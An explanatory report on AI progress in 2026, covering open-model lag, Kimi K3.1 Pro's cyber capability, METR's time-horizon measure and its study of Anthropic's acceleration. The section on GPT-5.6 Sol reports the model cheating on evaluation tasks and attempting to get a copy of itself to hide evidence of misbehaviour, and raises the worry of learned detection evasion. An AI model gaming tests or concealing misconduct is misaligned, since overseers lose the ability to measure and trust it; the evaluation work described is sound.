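The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that reasoning models can do more than repeat known solutions. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm in October, with no human input, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Work with Anthropic's Fable model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find. These results do not settle what RL contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test the corresponding base models with the same tools and budget.

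On long tasks the distinction may not matter much in practice, because an improvement in reliability can let a model produce results that were practically unobtainable before. If a proof needs 100 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, as in the earlier hundred-step example, the success rate is 37%.

Safety testers cannot safely treat the results of heavily sampling a base model as a ceiling on what later training might bring out. That approach assumes RL never takes a model beyond its base, and the evidence for this is too weak to rely on. Even if RL never did, distillation can. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts they allowed.

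### Capability without the original safeguards

A developer's safety plan covers its own models, so once other companies can reproduce an ability, it may reach users without the first developer's safeguards. OpenAI could filter requests to o1, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but it could do none of this with R1.

Some of DeepSeek's safeguards are part of its online service. There, a keyword list flags risky conversations, and a second model checks them against written rules and can retract the reply. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this system and 8.5% with it. People who download the weights get the model without this system. DeepSeek advises them to build a similar filter, but its licence does not require one. DeepSeek also acknowledges that further fine-tuning can weaken the refusals trained into the model.

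A closed developer's safeguards on a new ability provide temporary protection, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind at release, which is also how long after o1-preview it came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

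Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at 4 months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests.

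Planners should use the lag for the specific ability that concerns them, and seven months is much more useful than three. All of these lags start when a closed model becomes public. Its developer will have known about the ability earlier and can use the time before release to warn defenders.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

By mid-2026, open models could carry out simple cyberattacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testing institutes examined it in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of an attack on average, according to TechInformed. The previous best open model had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes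 concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards did not hinder the attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot AI took more care with the next version, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. The company noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as post-training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it concluded that the ability came from security material in the general training data and security tasks among the RL problems. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

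It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

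The comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard. This safeguard achieved little. Post-training would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and removing the explicit security material reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. Skill at finding and exploiting flaws seems to overlap heavily with programming skill, so most of it remains after the filtering. Attackers can also make more than three attempts, and anyone with the weights can try training the missing material back in.

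In a statement quoted by AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It maintained that closed models already available for at least three months were better at hacking. It also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that gets little attention. This kind of rule sets no fixed limit, because the level Moonshot would accept for open weights rises each time a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking.

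### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

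If the official is right, protecting a model's weights from theft is not enough to keep its abilities from spreading, because a rival can train its own model on the answers the developer sells. Hiding the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, makes this harder because the reasoning is the most useful part to copy. Some copying may also be unintentional. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train V3-Base on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

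## METR's time horizon: measuring how fast agents improve

How much a lag of four or seven months matters depends on how far the leading models advance in that time. The best-known measure of their pace is the time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR introduced it in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of the results with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. By mid-2026, the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that METR could no longer measure their time horizons reliably.

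### Timing people, then agents

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to real work and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the time a skilled person needs for a task as the scale instead.

METR assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could score. The shortest 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of these, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to around 30 hours. For example, fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person about 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour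 task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

To find these lengths, the researchers used more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The professionals averaged about five years' experience and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers used estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

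They then gave the same tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so each task needs several runs, and METR currently does six.

### From success rates to a horizon

The last step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length has the same effect on the exponent, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

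Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and b = 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%.

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which the predicted probability of success is 0.8. At that length, b(log2 h − log2 t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.31. Halving two hours 2.31 times gives about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio across the models they tested.

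On this curve, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The right success rate depends on the use. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a success rate far above 50%, while an attacker who can keep trying may accept a much lower one.

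### Task length is not running time

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work by itself for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent could also run for days and have a short horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

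A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across the whole dataset. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because many failures are on tasks that the model fails every time.

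The human times also assume a person who is new to the project. METR recommends thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so a task that counts as two hours on METR's scale might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

METR published a separate article by Thomas Kwa in January 2026 to correct misreadings of the measure.

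### A doubling time that has shortened

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. METR's main estimates are as follows.

| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year | Leading horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019, 170 tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times | about 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, 228 tasks | about 4.3 months | 7 times | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
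| November 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times | about a work week (GPT-6 Astra) |

The November figures come from The Information, as Faisal reports them.

The drop in doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 partly reflects a change in method. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228 tasks, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. The new tasks reduced the figure for models since 2023 to 131 days. So roughly half of the drop came from starting the trend line in 2023, and the other half came mainly from changing the tasks. GPT-4's horizon was lower on the new tasks and GPT-5's was higher, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

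METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is shorter than the November 2026 figure of 3.6 months but based on fewer models. The estimates in the table therefore do not prove that progress sped up steadily through 2026, but they do show that it has been much faster than the original doubling time of seven months. As a rough check, going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months, though the two measurements used different tasks.

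Estimates from other data vary more. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' successes and failures, rather than timed human attempts, to estimate how long tasks would take people. It found a doubling time of about six months and put the best model's horizon at roughly two hours in February 2026, when METR's estimate for the leading model was more than twice that. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, warns against reading horizons as universal constants, because they depend on the tasks and on the people used for comparison.

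The 2025 paper forecast that, if the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, reaching 167 hours takes a little over two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would get there in about July 2027, more than a year before the forecast range begins.

### Running out of hard tasks

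To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. When a model completes nearly every task, a few failures on the longest ones determine where the curve crosses 50%, and changing one or two results can move the horizon by many hours.

METR's estimates became much less precise within a few months. In November 2025 it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, but Cotra, who works at METR, gives the range as 5.3 to 66 hours. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours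 were unreliable.

METR had anticipated this problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January revision had already raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest, so the human times were least certain for the long tasks now needed to test the best models.

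Timing professionals on long tasks is expensive. In the original study, only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks longer than 30 seconds succeeded. At that rate, getting four successful times for one 40-hour task would take about eight attempts, or up to 320 hours of professional work. Each task also needs clear instructions and a scoring program that an agent can't exploit.

METR's November 2026 results come from a new suite with more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues warn in their report's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

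### One model, three horizons

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating as well as the shortage of long tasks made the model's time horizon hard to estimate. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by means that the test does not allow. With METR's standard scaffolding, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

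| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart, which is about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting range extends up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

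METR's standard method is reasonable for ranking models by what they did, but less suitable for showing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

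METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not be able to fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Testing Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1

Earlier that month, METR (2026) had evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks instead of the full suite, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which metrics and information to focus on.

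These failures did not provide an upper bound, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. It judged the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that view. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

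Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists 1 September as the release date of the next version, Mythos 5.1. For that model, METR relied largely on information from Anthropic.

The trend is a sensible starting point when direct evidence is scarce, but it is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it. Testers most need to notice sudden jumps, such as the one in Mythos Preview's hacking ability earlier in 2026, and assuming that the next model will be on trend rules them out in advance. The developer's own evidence can fill the gap only if it is complete and outsiders can examine it.

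### Time and access for outside testers

A time-horizon test usually takes at least one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. METR first has to set up access, choose scaffolding and fix spurious failures on a separate group of practice tasks. During the main test, computer systems break or tasks turn out to be faulty, and staff have to restart runs. Software and people then search the results for cheating, several reviewers check the suspicious runs, and METR calculates the horizon.

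Two weeks is short compared with a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR took much longer to replace its tasks, with nearly ten months between the January and November suites. METR also lacks the staff to test every important model. When it updated its chart in May 2026, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Developers control much of the evidence that testers see. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had much better access than Apollo Research had to o1, whose reasoning Apollo could not read. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and had not changed its conclusions because of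 it. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also interpreted the cheating in light of what OpenAI had told it about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and that the company had reported them. It said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers with only a finished model and a couple of weeks cannot distinguish learned evasion from a real improvement.

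Anthropic agreed to different terms for a study of research speed that METR published in November. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How accurate are the hours?

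METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing difficulty to rise at different rates for different task lengths. The assumption holds quite well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly increases with length. For an AI model, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average only slightly harder than one that takes 3.

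This means equal multiples on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. A model needs to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than the standard approach did, on all 12 measures the two authors used. The old and new curves differ most for models of the GPT-4 era and nearly coincide for the strongest models.

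Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting task difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on this kind of task, even where its figures in hours are inaccurate.

They are more doubtful about extending the chart, because difficulty might stop rising steadily again among tasks longer than a day. If difficulty were nearly flat for tasks between 20 and 100 hours long, a model's horizon could jump fivefold with little change in ability. Their paper came out in October, before METR's results on longer tasks, and those tasks need the same check.

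The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

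METR estimates how long tasks take people from successful attempts only, which has a smaller effect. People who fail a task might have needed much longer to finish it, so leaving them out makes the task seem shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Errors like these have little effect on the growth rate. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the line on the chart moves up but its slope stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on its harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, it would have underestimated the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

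Both reanalyses support relying more on the growth rate than on any single horizon estimate. For example, a safety plan might require extra safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon estimate is more than one doubling, so at the recent pace, the date when a model reaches that limit is uncertain by more than four months.

### Work that a program cannot score

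The more serious doubts concern the choice of tasks. A program can score nearly all the tasks in METR's original suite, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers have therefore trained models most effectively on the kind of work METR used to measure them.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but had improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents also perform substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR also studied nine benchmarks from other fields, including science and robotics, and found that horizons differed greatly in length but grew at broadly similar rates.

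METR's November 2026 tests covered more work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. METR includes tasks like these because AI research requires choices that are slow or difficult to check, such as which research direction to pursue.

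Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a single employer with its own standards, and an employee usually knows much more about the organisation than METR's contractors know about their tasks. But a company deciding whether to give work to an agent also has to compare the agent with its own employees.

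Naam has made the strongest claim about the gap, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He calculates a 41-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons at Google, alongside the 33-fold gap at OpenAI, both for models of matching ability at an 80% success rate. He also estimates that the leading 80% horizon on 1 September should have been 26.7 hours if benchmarks were a good guide, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

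The comparison is indirect because Naam calculated the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. METR did not measure it. An error in the conversion would affect all of his ratios.

The two kinds of task length may also assume different people doing the work. If OpenAI and Google used the time that a task would take their own staff, who know the projects, then the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That would reduce the gap from 33 or 41 times to between 2 and 8 times. METR has also always said that its tasks are tidier than real work.

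Impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam discusses, could widen the gap further. Suppose a tenth of the requests in a company's records were impossible to complete, perhaps because the needed information doesn't exist. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. For the model with a two-hour horizon in the earlier example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to 11. The 50% horizon would shrink by a smaller proportion.

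None of this explains Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant difference between contractors and staff would not change the growth rate, and neither would a constant share of impossible tasks. If the slower growth continues, METR's doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly agents are taking over ordinary research work. It could still be a good guide to their progress in hacking, where an attacker can often check the result automatically.

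The evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company, and staff may have given the agents harder tasks over that period. Naam credits METR with recognising the gap and working to improve its tests. He is more critical of Anthropic, which has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

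## METR's study of Anthropic: why advances come every few months

Anthropic let METR study its internal data in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

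The cause of the faster pace matters to planners as much as the pace itself. If the cause is a one-off change, such as a new way of training, progress should slow again once developers have got most of the benefit. If better models help to build better models, the pace could keep rising, and a plan that assumes last year's rate would fall further behind every year.

### What METR could see and publish

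METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR called its access unprecedented, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included measurements of pretraining and RL, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it had not asked to.

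METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed so much of the evidence to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, since rivals would want to know what makes Anthropic's research faster. But the removal leaves the public with a weaker case than the one METR saw. The removed evidence did not settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

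### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because any one benchmark stays informative for only a year or two, the ECI links old benchmarks to new ones through the models that took both. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using a curve much like the one METR fits to task lengths:

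score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 100, a newer one has a difficulty of 120, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 100 scores 50% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. A model at 120 scores 88% and 50%, and a model at 140 scores 98% and 88%. Anyone who watched only the old benchmark would see a gain of 38 points and then one of 10, and might think progress had slowed, even though the index rises by 20 both times. In November 2026, Epoch moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of its uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

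To measure a speed-up, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date, fits one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If a company gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, the speed-up is 1.9. Changing the units of the index would multiply both slopes by the same number, so the ratio would stay the same. This method assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to check.

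METR obtained the following results.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

### How the estimate could mislead

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of doubling. Bot Mutiny gives two interpretations from METR, which did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the apparent speed-up would only be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading.

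A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. If a company gains 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, that year's total is 19, but the next year's may be 10 again. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could explain Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as this kind of jump. That explanation is much harder to defend with the unreleased models included, because they stayed on the steeper line after the jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Brinsa explains that METR dated each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, to place it on the same timeline as public models.

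The benchmarks also cover only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. As the real-task data from OpenAI showed, progress on benchmarks may be much faster than progress in everyday work. METR said this could lead it to overstate the speed-up, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within METR's team.

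Every version of the calculation gives a number above one, so some acceleration on this kind of task is likely. The public evidence for a full doubling is weaker.

### Causes other than AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, if progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, so the other possible causes are worth examining.

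Many causes of fast AI progress don't make it accelerate. For example, if training compute has grown by the same multiple every year, that growth helps explain the fast pace but not any acceleration.

Shorter training cycles are a good example. A developer can run a new round of RL on an existing base model without repeating the pretraining. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip hours on R1, about a twentieth of the 2.8 million hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for the model it was built on. Moonshot added post-training to Kimi K3 and released the result as K3.1 Pro 99 days after the original. A company that works this way can announce something every few months. But splitting a year's improvement into four releases instead of one doesn't make progress any faster.

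Pretraining has also kept improving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. The loss falls over time, as it does on the curve OpenAI published a month earlier.

Growth in RL compute is a stronger candidate for the cause of a real bend in the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January revision, argues that developers could raise their spending on RL very quickly because it started as a small share of the total. If total training compute triples each year and RL's share rises from 5% to 50% in one year, RL compute grows 30-fold. The next year, the share can at most double, so RL compute can grow no more than sixfold, and after that it can only triple each year. A burst of progress from this source therefore has to end, and the post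 expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

This fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed to Anthropic's faster pace in late 2025. It fits less well with 2026, when the faster pace continued through October. But the forecast could still come true in 2027, and outsiders can't tell how much room for growth remains without the redacted figures on RL compute.

Developers also spend more on inference, to let models reason for longer and to run many agents in parallel. Epoch estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra inference may raise benchmark scores directly if testers give each model a larger inference budget than the last. It also gives researchers more automated help, so part of its effect counts as AI speeding up AI development.

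The same is true of better algorithms, which show up partly as lower prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 13 times as many attempts of the same quality a year later. But if Claude helped to find the cheaper method, the saving is one way AI speeds up research, and listing both as separate causes would count it twice.

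### Why launches come every week or two

Competition explains much of why AI seems to advance constantly. Five developers that each release a model every three months together make 20 releases a year, or one about every 18 days, even if none of them is speeding up. With eight such developers, the gap falls to about 11 days.

Releases in 2026 were more frequent than this. Anthropic released its strongest models in February (Opus 4.6), April (Mythos Preview), June (Mythos 5), September (Mythos 5.1) and November (Mythos 5.2), or about one every ten weeks, and released others in between. From mid-October to late November, Google released two versions of Gemini 4, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic released its two 5.2 models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).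 Counting the two 5.2 models as one launch, five developers made six launches in about seven weeks, or one every eight days. This period was probably unusually busy, and several of the launches were updates to models only a few months old.

Industry-wide totals can also mislead, because their growth can speed up just from a faster-growing company becoming a larger part of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

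In a simple example, one company starts with 90% of total revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold a year. Total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Progress at the leading edge of AI capability could accelerate in the same way if a developer that was already improving faster took the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic only with its own past.

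### The threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

A doubling has a particular meaning at Anthropic because the company's safety plan uses it as a threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, asks whether AI can automate research in key fields, including AI itself. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

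1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capability at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of two rates, the one it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
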